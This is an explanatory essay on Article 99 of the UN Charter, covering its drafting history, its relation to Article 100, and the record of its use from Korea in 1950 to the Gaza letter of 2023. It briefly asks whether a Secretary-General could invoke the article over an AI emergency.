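# Article 99 of the UN Charter and the Secretary-General's power to alert the Security Council to an AI emergency

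## The Secretary-General, the Security Council and the wording of Article 99

Article 99 of the Charter, the treaty that founded the United Nations in 1945, is a single sentence. It allows the Secretary-General to alert the Security Council to "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, and the Security Council is the body of fifteen states with primary responsibility for international peace. No other provision of the Charter lets one person, acting on personal judgement and without a request from any government, put a threat before the Council.

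Secretaries-General have cited the article only a handful of times. It came up again in 2026 because the UN is choosing a new Secretary-General. In *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*, an update to their handbook on Council procedure, Sievers and Daws (2026) report that questioners in the General Assembly, where all member states sit, asked each of the six candidates how they might be more activist in the post, including by using Article 99. The article is also relevant to a danger that nobody had in mind in 1945, an emergency caused by an artificial intelligence system.

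### The Council and the veto

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can determine that a threat to peace exists, impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. The Charter obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions.

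Under Article 27 of the Charter, each member of the Council has one vote. Decisions about procedure, such as what to put on the agenda, need nine votes from any members. All other decisions need nine votes, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. In practice, a decision can still pass if a permanent member abstains, but a single permanent member can veto it by voting no, even if the other fourteen members support it.

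The veto limits what the Council can do with a warning. It gives no member a way to stop the Secretary-General from issuing one.

### An administrator who takes no instructions

Most of the Charter's provisions on the Secretary-General are administrative. Article 97 makes the Secretary-General the "chief administrative officer" of the organisation, and the General Assembly appoints that person on the Security Council's recommendation. Under Article 98, the Secretary-General acts in that capacity at meetings of the Assembly, the Security Council and two other councils, carries out other functions those bodies assign, and reports to the Assembly each year.

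The veto also applies to the appointment of the Secretary-General. After signing the Charter, the founding governments set up a commission to prepare the new institutions. Its report of December 1945 concluded that the Council's nomination of a Secretary-General, including for a renewed term, needs the agreement of every permanent member (Preparatory Commission of the United Nations, 1945).

The commission also decided that the bodies in which states sit would frame and adopt policy. The Secretariat, meaning the Secretary-General and the staff, would do the preparatory work for decisions and then carry them out. Article 99 is an exception, since it lets the Secretary-General start a political discussion among states.

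Article 100 protects a Secretary-General who does so. It forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to "seek or receive instructions from any Government", and it requires each member state not to try to influence them. The Preparatory Commission of the United Nations said that during their appointments the Secretary-General and the staff would be "the servants only of the United Nations", whatever their nationality. It also advised governments not to offer a retiring Secretary-General, at least immediately, any post in which confidential knowledge from the job could embarrass other states.

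Articles 99 and 100 therefore depend on each other. A warning sent on a government's orders would breach the Charter and carry little more weight than a letter from that government. Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, called the Council together over the Congo in 1960. According to Sievers and Daws, he told the Soviet representative in reply that the request was his own initiative and that he had not acted at the behest of the Congolese government.

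### Four phrases

Four phrases in the article's 26 words decide how far the power reaches.

The phrase "may bring to the attention" leaves the Secretary-General free to stay silent, although Hammarskjöld took a stricter view when he spoke to the Council in 1961 of the "obligations" of his office under Article 99. The phrase also limits the power to alerting the Council. Once a Secretary-General raises a matter under the article, the Council's rules oblige its President to call a meeting, but the Secretary-General has no vote there. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter*, an explainer by the law professor Uche Ewelukwa Ofodile, points out that the Secretary-General cannot issue a binding ceasefire order either. The wording does not specify a form, so a letter, a speech or a telephone call would all fit it, which is one reason why counts of the article's use differ so widely.

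The Preparatory Commission of the United Nations read "any matter" as "any matter (not merely any dispute or situation)". This makes it broader than Article 35 of the Charter, which lets member states bring to the Council a "dispute" or a "situation" that might lead to international friction. Because a matter, unlike a dispute, does not require parties who disagree, on a plain reading the Secretary-General could raise an epidemic or a failing piece of infrastructure before any two governments had quarrelled over it, provided that in the Secretary-General's opinion it might threaten international peace and security.

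The words "in his opinion" leave the judgement to the Secretary-General, who does not have to prove the threat, win a vote on whether it exists or find a government that agrees. The article sets no standard of evidence. The commission relied on the Secretary-General's character as the safeguard, writing that using the article would demand "the highest qualities of political judgment, tact and integrity". The opinion does not legally bind anyone else. Under Article 39 the Council makes its own finding on whether a threat to the peace exists, and a permanent member can veto that finding.

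Finally, the matter need only be one that "may threaten" peace. This wording lets a Secretary-General raise a possible threat before any harm occurs, which suits a power meant for early warning. But the threat must be to "the maintenance of international peace and security", and a disaster can kill a great many people without obviously meeting that description. This phrase is hardest to apply when the danger comes from a machine rather than an army.

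### From the League of Nations to San Francisco

The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, also had a Secretary-General and a Council. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, entered into force on 10 January 1920, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. Article 11 of the Covenant made any war or threat of war a concern of the whole League. In such an emergency the Secretary-General had to summon the Council at once "on the request of any Member", but the article gave him no power to call a meeting without a request. It also recognised the "friendly right" of each member to bring to the attention of the Assembly or the Council circumstances that threatened peace. The phrase "bring to the attention" was thus already in use in 1919 for a right of states, and Article 99 later used it for a right of the Secretary-General.

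The Preparatory Commission of the United Nations called the Article 99 power "a quite special right" that went beyond any power the head of an international organisation had previously held. Stephen Schwebel, an American international lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, thought this slightly exaggerated. In *The Origins and Development of Article 99 of the Charter*, first published in 1951, Schwebel (1994) points out that early drafts of the League of Nations Covenant would have given the League's Secretary-General powers approaching those of Article 99, and that the negotiators in Paris left them out of the final treaty. The League's first two Assemblies then passed resolutions giving him powers "remarkably similar" to the ones in the Charter.

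Schwebel still judged Article 99 "a departure of consequence", because it changed the express constitutional position of the office. Powers written into the Charter are harder to remove, because an amendment needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Council, whereas an assembly can undo its own resolution at its next session.

Four of the five states that would soon hold vetoes agreed, before smaller countries had any say, that the Secretary-General should be able to go to the Security Council unprompted. The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944, and on 7 October they reached unanimous recommendations for a new world organisation (Wright, *The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals and the League of Nations Covenant*). The official index to the records of the San Francisco conference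 (United Nations, 1955) traces Article 99 back to the third paragraph of the chapter on the Secretariat in those proposals.

By contrast, the Dumbarton Oaks proposals contained no text comparable to Article 100, according to the index. The article's ban on instructions entered the Charter at San Francisco, where the four sponsoring powers and several smaller countries, including New Zealand, Norway and Uruguay, submitted proposals or comments on the subject.

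The San Francisco conference ran from 25 April to 26 June 1945. Czechoslovakia, Mexico, the Philippines, Uruguay and Venezuela submitted amendments or comments on the paragraph that became Article 99. Speakers from Canada, Egypt, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Uruguay and Venezuela debated it in the responsible committee on 1 June, and the committee adopted a text the next day. Venezuela raised the point in another committee on 6 June but did not change the outcome. The full conference approved the Charter on 25 June.

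Histories of the article commonly report that some delegations wanted to turn the power into a duty and that others wanted to extend it to the General Assembly. Neither change appears in the Charter, where Article 99 uses "may" rather than "shall" and mentions only the Security Council. The United Nations index gives names, dates and page references but not the wording of the amendments, so it does not show which government proposed what, or why each proposal failed.

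The Secretary-General did get a way to raise matters in the Assembly, through its rules of procedure. The provisional rules, drafted by the Preparatory Commission of the United Nations, put on the agenda of each regular session any item that the Secretary-General "deems it necessary" to raise. But they also required the agenda to go out to members sixty days before the session opened, so this route was unsuited to emergencies.

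The commission's account of Article 99 deserves some weight as a guide to what governments thought they had agreed. The commission's executive committee had fourteen member states, including all five future permanent members of the Security Council. The commission approved the passage as an explanation of its recommendations and asked the Assembly to pass it to the Secretary-General "for his guidance". It is therefore an early reading shared by states, though it binds nobody. The commission acknowledged that it was "impossible to foresee how this Article will be applied".

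### Why an official, when states could already speak

Every UN member could bring a threat to the Council under Article 35, so the drafters did not need Article 99 for threats that some government was willing to raise. The commission did not explain why the Secretary-General should also have this right, but its description of the office and later experience suggest the reasons.

One reason for the Secretary-General to have this power is that states sometimes all prefer silence. A small country may fear the neighbour it would have to accuse, and a permanent member may be protecting an ally or itself. Walter Dorn, a scholar of early warning at the UN, is quoted by JURIST as saying that the major powers will alert the Council to matters when they see the need, and that when they do not, it usually means "they do not want them brought up". An official who takes no instructions from governments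 can raise those matters instead. The major powers' reluctance also explains why so few Secretaries-General have tried. Forcing an unwelcome subject onto the Council's agenda risks angering its members, and any one of the permanent five can veto a second term.

Another reason is the information the Secretary-General receives from governments. The commission expected the Secretary-General to act as a mediator and informal adviser, and called him "a confidant of many governments". Someone in that position may learn of a danger in pieces from several governments before any one of them has the whole picture. This advantage exists only if governments know about the danger and choose to share what they know.

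Hammarskjöld went further in 1961, saying that the drafters considered Article 99 "more than any other" to have turned a purely administrative official into one with explicit political responsibility. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* quotes the remark. He had an interest in that reading because he had expanded the office more than his predecessor had, and he was describing other people's intentions sixteen years after the Charter was drafted. The 1945 report partly supports him. It lists political functions among the six groups of duties that the Charter assigns to the Secretary-General, and it treats Article 99 as going beyond the political decisions that arise in administration.

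An AI emergency here means a sudden event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm across borders, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. States might stay quiet about such an event, for instance because the system belongs to a company in a permanent member's territory. Governments might also have told the Secretary-General nothing in confidence, because only the company's employees understand the event. Article 99 does not mention weapons, armies or states as the source of a threat. Whether a Secretary-General could use it over an AI emergency depends on how broadly "any matter" and "may threaten" can be read, and on what he or she could know in time to form an opinion. The decision to use it would also depend on who holds the office and what that person stands to lose.

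## What counts as using Article 99: the record from 1950 to 2017

The number of times Article 99 has been used depends on what counts as a use. Sievers and Daws report that totals range from four cases to more than a hundred. In an earlier version of their survey, *How many times have Secretaries-General acted under Article 99 of the Charter?* (2017), the low end was two. It rose by two between the versions, although only one undisputed new case occurred in that time, the letter on Gaza that Secretary-General António Guterres sent in December 2023.

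The classification also matters in practice because a Secretary-General's warning obliges the President to call a meeting only if it comes "under Article 99".

### Two strict definitions that pick out different cases

Dorn (2004), in *Early and Late Warning by the UN Secretary-General of Threats to Peace*, explains that in UN terminology "bring to the attention of the Security Council" means placing a new item on the Council's agenda. Under this strict definition, Article 99 covers only matters that the Council is not already discussing. Dorn finds three cases that qualify: the Congo in 1960, Iran in 1979 and Lebanon in 1989. JURIST gives the same three. A different strict count might include only the occasions on which a Secretary-General named the article to the Council.

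These two definitions produce different lists. In 1979 and 1989 the Secretary-General asked for a meeting in the language of the Charter, but neither request, as Sievers and Daws quote it, includes the words "Article 99". Hammarskjöld named the article to the Council over Tunisia in 1961, and Guterres did so over Gaza in 2023, but the Council was already dealing with both crises. The Congo is the only clear case that meets both definitions. Sievers and Daws do not list the cases behind either count, but the count of four is probably the standard three plus Gaza, and the count of two is probably the Congo plus Tunisia.

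The terms below describe what the Secretary-General did at the time. An invocation is a written or spoken statement to the Council that expressly cites Article 99. An implied use is an approach the Secretary-General makes to the Council on their own initiative, following the article's wording or purpose without citing it. An informal alert is a warning that the Secretary-General or senior staff give Council members by telephone, over lunch or in a closed discussion, rather than in a formal letter or a statement at a formal meeting.

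The high counts include implied uses and informal alerts. Dorn identifies more than a dozen implied invocations and notes that Secretaries-General have intervened in over a hundred conflicts, nearly always without formally using the article. Counting every unprompted warning as a use would soon bring the total to a hundred or more.

For cases without an express citation, Sievers and Daws suggest six tests:

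- whether the Secretary-General used the language of the article;
- whether he later described the step as a use of Article 99;
- whether the matter was absent from the list of matters of which the Council is "seized", meaning that it already has them formally under consideration;
- whether he asked the Council to meet or to take some other action;
- whether a state, or another body entitled to request a meeting, did so at the same time;
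- whether he spoke or wrote to the Council, and whether the UN published anything he wrote.

They do not weight these tests or say how many a case must pass. Wording and later description help show what the Secretary-General intended. Whether the matter was new and whether a state had made a request help show if he made a difference, since the Council would often have met without him. Publication affects how easily the Council can ignore him.

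### The Congo, July 1960

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Hammarskjöld had toured Africa that January and, according to Dorn, found the country ill-prepared to govern itself. He sent Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, to the independence ceremonies with a deliberately vague mandate to be available to the new government and report directly to him. Violence broke out almost at once, and Bunche cabled back what he saw, so Hammarskjöld already had his own source on the ground when the crisis reached New York.

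Belgium then sent troops, saying they were there to protect lives and maintain order. According to the UN's yearbook chapter on the crisis, *Questions Relating to the Situation in the Republic of the Congo (Leopoldville)*, the Congolese President and Prime Minister asked Hammarskjöld for military assistance in cables of 12 and 13 July. In the cables, they called the arrival of the Belgian troops aggression and blamed "colonialist machinations" for the secession declared by the authorities in Katanga province.

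The Congolese leaders had written to the Secretary-General, not the Council. On 13 July Hammarskjöld wrote to the Council's President about a matter which "in my opinion, may threaten the maintenance of international peace and security". He asked for an urgent meeting, suggesting 8:30 that evening. Because he used Article 99's wording without naming the article, Security Council Report's *Article 99 and Providing the Security Council with Early Warning* calls the letter an implicit invocation.

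The Council met at the hour Hammarskjöld had proposed. According to the official record of the UN Security Council's *873rd Meeting* (1960), the members first argued about the agenda, whose only item was his letter. The Soviet representative, Sobolev, wanted to add the Congolese telegram accusing Belgium of aggression. Hammarskjöld answered that the telegrams did not mention the Council, so it was not for him to list them, though the Council could. The American representative, Lodge, objected that the Congo could ask for a meeting itself and had not. Sobolev dropped the point, and the Council adopted the agenda unchanged.

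The President, Correa of Ecuador, then announced that the Council was meeting at the request of the Secretary-General. Hammarskjöld began by explaining the reason "for my request, under Article 99 of the Charter". The Congo case counts as an invocation in the sense used here because he cited the article in his speech.

The quarrel over the agenda had some substance, because a meeting called on a Congolese complaint would have begun with the question of Belgium's guilt, and several of Belgium's allies sat on the Council. The meeting on the Secretary-General's report began instead with a request for help. Hammarskjöld avoided the question of guilt, saying that it was not for him to pronounce on the legal and political aspects of the Belgian intervention. He did conclude that the troops were a source of internal tension and potentially of international tension.

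He also told the Council that the lasting solution was for the Congo's own security administration to keep order, and that he had already agreed to provide technical assistance for that. He recommended sending a UN force until the assistance took effect. The force would use arms only in self-defence and take no side in internal conflicts. He intended to recruit first from African states and to take no units from the permanent members.

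Tunisia proposed a resolution along these lines, which also called on Belgium to withdraw. The Soviet Union tried to add a condemnation of "armed aggression" and a demand for immediate withdrawal, but the Council, which then had eleven members, rejected those amendments by seven votes to two with two abstentions. It adopted the Tunisian text as Resolution 143 on 14 July, less than a day after Hammarskjöld's letter, by eight votes to none, with China, France and the United Kingdom abstaining. The United States and the Soviet Union both voted in favour, despite the Cold War.

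The UN force deployed quickly, with 3,500 troops in place by 20 July, over 8,000 by 25 July and over 11,000 by the end of the month. The first Belgian contingent left the capital, Leopoldville, on 16 July. The political agreement was less secure, and on 17 July the Congolese leaders warned that they would have to ask the Soviet Union to intervene if the UN could not get the Belgian troops out within two days. The Council responded on the night of 21 July with a unanimous resolution that called for a speedy Belgian withdrawal and asked all states not to undermine the Congo's territorial integrity.

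Katanga proved harder. Moïse Tshombe, who led the breakaway provincial government, told Hammarskjöld on 3 August that he would resist the UN force. Bunche visited the province the next day and reported that troops would probably meet armed opposition. The force had no authority to fight its way in, so Hammarskjöld cancelled the deployment and went back to the Council. Later that month the Council declared the force's entry into Katanga necessary, by nine votes to none with France and Italy abstaining, but repeated that the force must not influence any internal conflict. In February 1961 the Council went further, according to the UN yearbook for that year, with a resolution that called for measures to prevent civil war, "including the use of force if necessary in the last resort", and an investigation into the death of the former Prime Minister, Patrice Lumumba.

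The force numbered almost 20,000 at its peak and stayed for about four years. Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in 1961 while travelling in the region to work on the conflict.

Dorn classes the Congo as a late warning, and the dates support him. Fighting had begun, foreign troops had landed and a province had seceded before Hammarskjöld wrote to the Council. He got a quick decision because he had independent information, a government had asked for help, his proposal was specific, and no permanent member was determined to stop it. Article 99 contributed little to that decision beyond getting him a meeting on his own terms. After the first night, the operation depended on the Council's resolutions and on governments' willingness to supply troops.

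### Tehran in 1979 and Lebanon in 1989

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The Council's President consulted the members and appealed for the hostages' release on 9 November, but the Council did not formally take up the crisis. On 25 November Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim wrote to the President that in his opinion the crisis "poses a serious threat to international peace and security". He asked for an urgent meeting "in the exercise of my responsibility under the Charter".

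The Council met two days later, and its President told members that they were meeting on the basis of the Secretary-General's letter. Waldheim spoke first and called on both countries to exercise maximum restraint. On 4 December the Council adopted Resolution 457, which called for the release of the hostages and authorised Waldheim to take "all appropriate measures" to implement it. He flew to Tehran on 31 December with a four-point proposal, which the Iranians rejected.

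Waldheim obtained a prompt meeting and a resolution, but neither freed any hostages. When the United States proposed sanctions on Iran to enforce the Council's demand, the Soviet Union vetoed the draft resolution in January 1980. The Iranians held the hostages for 444 days and released them after the Algiers Accords of 1981, as Deccan Herald's *Past wars where Article 99 of UN Charter was invoked* recounts.

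Javier Pérez de Cuéllar reused Waldheim's formula almost word for word ten years later. On 15 August 1989, with violence around Beirut at a level he called unprecedented in fourteen years of conflict, he wrote that the crisis "poses a serious threat to international peace and security" and, exercising his responsibility under the Charter, asked for an urgent meeting. The Council met the same day and appealed for a ceasefire.

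Deccan Herald reports that Pérez de Cuéllar specifically referred to Article 99, but the request quoted by Sievers and Daws mentions only "the Charter of the United Nations". In a report later that year, he wrote that he had felt compelled, for the first time in his tenure, "to invoke Article 99". In his memoir, however, he wrote that he had resorted to the procedure "only two other times". Sievers and Daws conclude that one of these must have been the war between Iran and Iraq, but nobody has identified the other. In January 1987 he had called on the Council to consult about ending that war, perhaps at the level of foreign ministers, and the Council later unanimously ordered a ceasefire.

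Under the definitions used here, Tehran and Lebanon are implied uses, though the strongest in the record. The UN treats both as full invocations, with good reason, because in each case the Secretary-General used the article's language, requested a meeting in an official letter and got one as a result. Omitting the article's number made no difference, because the Council's President was willing to act on the letter. Lebanon also shows that the requirement of a new matter is hard to apply. Dorn counts it as an item that the Secretary-General brought to the Council, yet UN peacekeepers had been in southern Lebanon under a Council mandate since 1978.

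### When a state was there first

In several disputed cases, the Secretary-General spoke about a crisis that a government had already brought to the Council. The earliest was on 25 June 1950, when the Council met at the request of the United States hours after North Korea invaded the South. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, spoke first, called the situation "a threat to international peace" and told the Council that it had a clear duty to restore peace. That September he told the General Assembly that he had invoked Article 99 "for the first time" in June.

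Korea in 1950 was at most a weak implied use of Article 99, because Lie did not cite the article to the Council or request the meeting. According to Dorn, Lie learned of the attack from an American official who telephoned him at midnight. Lie's contribution was to cable the UN's own commission in Korea for a report and circulate its reply to members, which gave them confirmation that did not come from Washington. The Council was able to condemn the attack and then call on UN members to help repel it only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings.

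Hammarskjöld deliberately avoided invoking Article 99 over Laos in September 1959. Laos had accused North Vietnam of aggression and asked him for an emergency UN force. He asked the Council's President to convene a meeting urgently, and the President convened it on his own authority. At the meeting Hammarskjöld said that he was not invoking Article 99 and that he did not know enough to judge the facts. According to Dorn, invoking the article would have made the matter substantive, and the United States wanted to set up a fact-finding committee by a procedural vote, which the Soviet Union could not veto. The American proposal passed over Soviet objections. The committee later found the Laotian allegations overstated.

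In the Laos case, therefore, the Secretary-General deliberately did not use Article 99. He lacked the facts, but he got the Council to meet and send investigators by not claiming that peace was under threat. A Secretary-General who heard of an AI emergency through fragmentary and contested reports might face a similar choice.

Around the same time, Hammarskjöld also kept the article in reserve. When planning a UN diplomatic presence for Jordan, he foresaw circulating its findings as official documents if ordinary diplomacy failed. The UN's commentary on the Charter records his view that serious findings might indicate a threat "in the sense of Article 99" and that this possibility lent "added weight" to the arrangements. He could use the prospect of a warning to put pressure on governments without issuing one.

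Tunisia in 1961 is the reverse of Laos, because Hammarskjöld cited Article 99 when he did not need it to get a meeting. French forces and Tunisians were fighting around Bizerte, and the Council had already met on 21 July at Tunisia's request. When it met again the next day, he referred to his obligations "under Article 99" and appealed urgently for immediate action, since a full settlement would take longer to negotiate. The Council voted ten to none for a ceasefire and a return of forces to their original positions. France refused to take part in the vote.

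Tunisia counts as an invocation here, but the UN's strict definition excludes it because the Council was already considering the matter. Sievers and Daws suggest a reading that reconciles the two, in which Hammarskjöld was alerting the Council to the need to act rather than the need to meet. On this reading, a Secretary-General can still use the article after the first meeting to put pressure on the Council. Guterres used it in much the same way over Gaza.

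U Thant, who succeeded Hammarskjöld, told the Council in April 1963 about his efforts to keep the civil war in Yemen from leading to a development that "might threaten the peace in the area". Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, were backing opposite sides. The governments concerned had agreed to accept UN observers and pay for them, and the Council approved the mission in June. This was an implied use of Article 99, in which Thant sought support for an arrangement he had already made.

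Waldheim's letter on Cyprus is more strongly worded but has a weaker claim to count as a use of Article 99. On 15 July 1974 the Greek Cypriot National Guard overthrew President Makarios. The next day Waldheim asked for a meeting, citing "the seriousness of this matter in relation to international peace and security" and the UN's involvement on the island, and the Council met that day. Sievers and Daws call the case for Article 99 "somewhat tenuous", because Cyprus was already on the Council's list and its government had also asked for a meeting. The meeting did little to prevent escalation, and the Council did not call for a ceasefire until 20 July, the day Turkey invaded.

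Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, and Waldheim responded slightly ahead of governments. The next day he wrote that the conflict was "in my opinion, a potentially grave threat to international peace and security", but he asked only for closed consultations. On 25 September he wrote again, suggesting that the Council consider the matter "with the utmost urgency". The Council met formally on 26 September at the request of two members, Mexico and Norway. It called for a ceasefire in Resolution 479, but the war went on for years. This was a clear implied use of Article 99. Waldheim took the initiative and used the article's language, though he left it to states to request the formal meeting.

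### Warnings that led to no meeting

The drafters of Article 99 had in mind a warning from the Secretary-General that no government wanted to give. Two letters from the 1970s come closest to this, and the Council ignored both.

In 1971 the Pakistani army was suppressing an independence movement in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and millions of refugees had fled to India. India, backed by the Soviet Union, and Pakistan, backed by the United States, both opposed UN political involvement. On 20 July Thant sent the Council's President a confidential memorandum warning that a major conflict in the subcontinent could easily expand. He described it as "the unusual step" of reporting on a question that was not on the Council's agenda. The members did nothing. He made the memorandum public in August, but the Council did not meet until war broke out between India and Pakistan in December, and then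 it could not agree on what to do.

Thant later called the July memorandum "an implied invocation of Article 99", according to Dorn. In a report of 3 December 1971, he also told the Council that he had been keeping its President informed "under the broad terms of Article 99". Read literally, those words would make the report an express invocation, but they described contacts from months earlier, and the war had started by the time he used them. The July memorandum, which could still have made a difference, is an implied use. It passes most of the tests: the matter was new to the Council, no state had asked for a meeting, and Thant later connected the memorandum with the article. However, he did not plainly ask for a meeting, and he began in private.

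His caution was deliberate. Governments and outside observers urged him to invoke the article over the war in Biafra, which tried to secede from Nigeria between 1967 and 1970. He refused, arguing that nothing could be "more divisive or useless" than invoking it when the Council had no real prospect of agreeing on a useful role.

Waldheim's letter of 30 March 1976 on the civil war in Lebanon has caused the most confusion. In the letter, which the UN never published, he wrote that the tragedy endangered "the wider peace of the area" and that it was "incumbent on me to draw the attention of the Council" to it. The Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of the year, although Syrian forces entered the country on 9 April.

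Sievers and Daws have given different answers on whether Waldheim cited Article 99 in his 1976 letter on Lebanon. Their *In 1976, Waldheim wrote an unpublished letter on Lebanon citing Art. 99* (2020) states that he explicitly noted his authority under the article. Their June 2026 survey, which quotes the letter's conclusion, states that he did not cite it explicitly. The later account is more reliable. It fits a New York Times report from the time, which suggested that Waldheim had avoided naming the article because a citation would have obliged the Council to hold a formal meeting, and Arab governments opposed "internationalizing" the conflict. A UN spokesman nonetheless told reporters that the letter was in accordance with Article 99, according to JTA's *Waldheim Issues Appeal to Security Council on Situation in Lebanon*, which also noted that Waldheim had not directly asked for a meeting.

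If Waldheim had cited Article 99, the case would show the Council disregarding an invocation. On the later account, he could have forced the Council to address the matter but chose wording vague enough to let it decline, which it did. On 16 March 1978, the day after Israel invaded southern Lebanon, he again drew the Council's attention to the gravity of the situation.

### From letters to telephone calls

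After 1989 no Secretary-General cited Article 99 to the Council until 2023, but warnings became more frequent and less formal. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who took office in 1992, raised the wars in the former Yugoslavia so often that Sievers and Daws consider his initiatives difficult to count. In April 1993 he wrote about the Bosnian Serb blockade of aid to Srebrenica and told members that they "may wish to consider" supportive action. In July he wrote about fighting around the Maslenica bridge in Croatia, and the Council met the next day and issued a statement of deep concern about the information in his letter. Both letters were implied uses of the article. Neither requested a meeting, and both concerned wars that the Council was already discussing.

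Kofi Annan's record shows that labels are a poor guide to whether Article 99 was used. On 1 April 2002 he arranged to brief the Council in closed consultations on the worsening violence in the Middle East, about three days after his previous briefing. Asked how the meeting had come about, his spokesperson said that, since Annan had taken the initiative, "it would be under Article 99". The spokesperson added that the Secretary-General and the Council worked so closely that it was now "a phone call and not a formal letter any more". Yet Annan later wrote of the article, "I myself have never found it necessary to use it." By the definitions used here he is right, because the calls were informal alerts about a matter the Council was already considering. If telephone calls counted, the total would run into the hundreds and would not help identify the cases in which a Secretary-General took a risk.

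Annan went further on Liberia. In a letter of 28 June 2003, he asked the Council to authorise a multinational force under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers enforcement, but he did not cite Article 99. He mentioned that this was his second such request in recent months.

The UN also tried to make informal warning routine. In November 2010 the United Kingdom, as President of the Council, started "horizon-scanning" briefings, in which the UN's political chief could raise any worrying situation, whether or not it was on the agenda. According to Security Council Report, they ran monthly for fourteen months, except when the United States held the presidency. They then became rarer and ended after December 2013, because some of the countries under discussion and several Council members objected. Later attempts also met resistance. Sievers and Daws leave such briefings out of their list because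 Council members, not the Secretary-General's staff, usually initiate them.

Informal warnings also have drawbacks. During the crisis in Sri Lanka, Ban Ki-moon briefed the Council once, informally, and did not formally raise the situation under Article 99. An internal UN review later identified the lack of a clear, formal early warning as a major lesson and recommended that the Secretary-General make "more regular and explicit use" of the power to convene the Council.

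That recommendation had already been made when Guterres wrote to the Council about Myanmar on 2 September 2017. Rohingya militants had carried out attacks on 25 August, and the army's violent response eventually drove more than 745,000 people into Bangladesh. Guterres cited his "responsibility to engage in preventing the outbreak or escalation of conflict". He warned that the crisis could become a humanitarian catastrophe and affect peace and security in neighbouring countries too.

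Guterres's letter did not name Article 99, but it appeared to be a use of it. In an article of 10 September, *Writing to the Council about Myanmar, Secretary-General Guterres acts under Article 99*, Sievers and Daws argued that the responsibility the letter referred to could only come from Article 99, because the Charter gives the Secretary-General no other general mandate on peace and security. They also pointed out that he had chosen an official, published letter when quieter channels were available. The Council had discussed Myanmar in closed consultations on 30 August without producing any document, so they read the letter as a call to act, like Hammarskjöld's appeal on Tunisia.

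Three days later a journalist asked Guterres about it. "I didn't invoke formally Article 99," he said, but he had "officially" drawn the Council's attention to it. He added that people sometimes give too much importance to formalities. Sievers and Daws now report both their reasoning and his denial. The denial settles that Myanmar was not an invocation, but his action was still an implied use of the article on almost any reading.

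Guterres got some of what he wanted. The Council held its first public briefing on Myanmar since 2009 and adopted a presidential statement in November, which carries less force than a resolution. It remained divided on anything stronger. No one can know whether citing the article would have achieved more. Despite his remark about formalities, he opened his letter on Gaza six years later by naming Article 99.

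### The cases compared

The third column of the table follows the definitions above, regardless of what the Secretary-General or later writers called the step. "Already seized" means the matter was formally before the Council when the Secretary-General acted.

| Date | Matter | Explicit or implied | Already seized? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1950 | Korea | Weak implied use; Lie later claimed an invocation | Yes, that day, at the request of the United States | Council condemned the attack and called for help to repel it |
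| September 1959 | Laos | Neither; Hammarskjöld said he was not invoking the article | No | Fact-finding committee, by procedural vote |
| July 1960 | Congo | Invocation, spoken at the meeting; implied in the letter | No | Meeting the same day; UN force authorised the next day |
| July 1961 | Tunisia | Invocation, spoken | Yes, since the previous day | Ceasefire resolution, 10–0; France did not take part |
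| July 1971 | East Pakistan | Implied; Thant cited the article in December | No | No meeting until war broke out in December |
| July 1974 | Cyprus | Weak implied use | Yes | Meeting the same day; ceasefire call only after Turkey invaded |
| March 1976 | Lebanon | Implied, in an unpublished letter | Not of the civil war | No formal meeting that year |
| November 1979 | Hostages in Tehran | Implied; the UN counts it as explicit | No | Meeting in two days; Resolution 457; later Soviet veto of sanctions |
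| September 1980 | Iran and Iraq | Implied | No formal meeting on the invasion yet | Consultations, then a meeting at the request of Mexico and Norway; Resolution 479 |
| January 1987 | Iran and Iraq | Weak implied use | Yes | Unanimous ceasefire resolution later that year |
| August 1989 | Lebanon | Implied; the UN counts it as explicit | Disputed | Meeting the same day; appeal for a ceasefire |
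| April and July 1993 | Former Yugoslavia | Implied | Yes | Statement of concern after the July letter |
| April 2002 | Middle East | Informal alert | Yes | Closed briefing |
| September 2017 | Myanmar | Implied; Guterres denied a formal invocation | Yes, since 2006 | Public briefing; presidential statement in November |

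## What an Article 99 letter sets in motion, and the Gaza letter of December 2023

The steps that follow an Article 99 letter come from the Security Council's rules of procedure and from habits its members have formed over eighty years, because the Charter does not set them out. A letter can force the Council to meet, but the Council's members decide whether it does anything further.

### The duty to call a meeting

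A Secretary-General who uses the article normally writes to the President of the Council, an office that rotates among the members each month. The President circulates the letter to the other members, and the UN publishes it as a numbered Council document. Under Rule 3, in the UN Security Council's *Chapter I*, the part of the rules that covers meetings, the President "shall call a meeting" if the Secretary-General raises any matter under Article 99. The same rule covers referrals from the General Assembly and from states that bring a dispute or situation under Article 35. Rule 2 requires the President to call a meeting whenever any one of the fifteen members asks.

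The duty is less firm than the word "shall" suggests, because it comes from the Council's own rules and not from the Charter. The Council adopted those rules at its first meeting, on 17 January 1946. According to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Rules of Procedure*, it has amended them eleven times, most recently in 1982, and they are still provisional. In their 2020 article on Waldheim's letter about Lebanon, Sievers and Daws pointed out that a UN body can suspend its own rules, either openly or by acting as if they did not apply. The Council would not have this freedom if the Charter itself required a meeting.

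The Council has used this freedom many times when states have asked it to meet. In August 2020 Pakistan's foreign minister asked it to convene urgently over Indian actions in Jammu and Kashmir. The Council held no formal meeting but later discussed the subject in closed consultations, which Pakistan could not attend because it was not a Council member.

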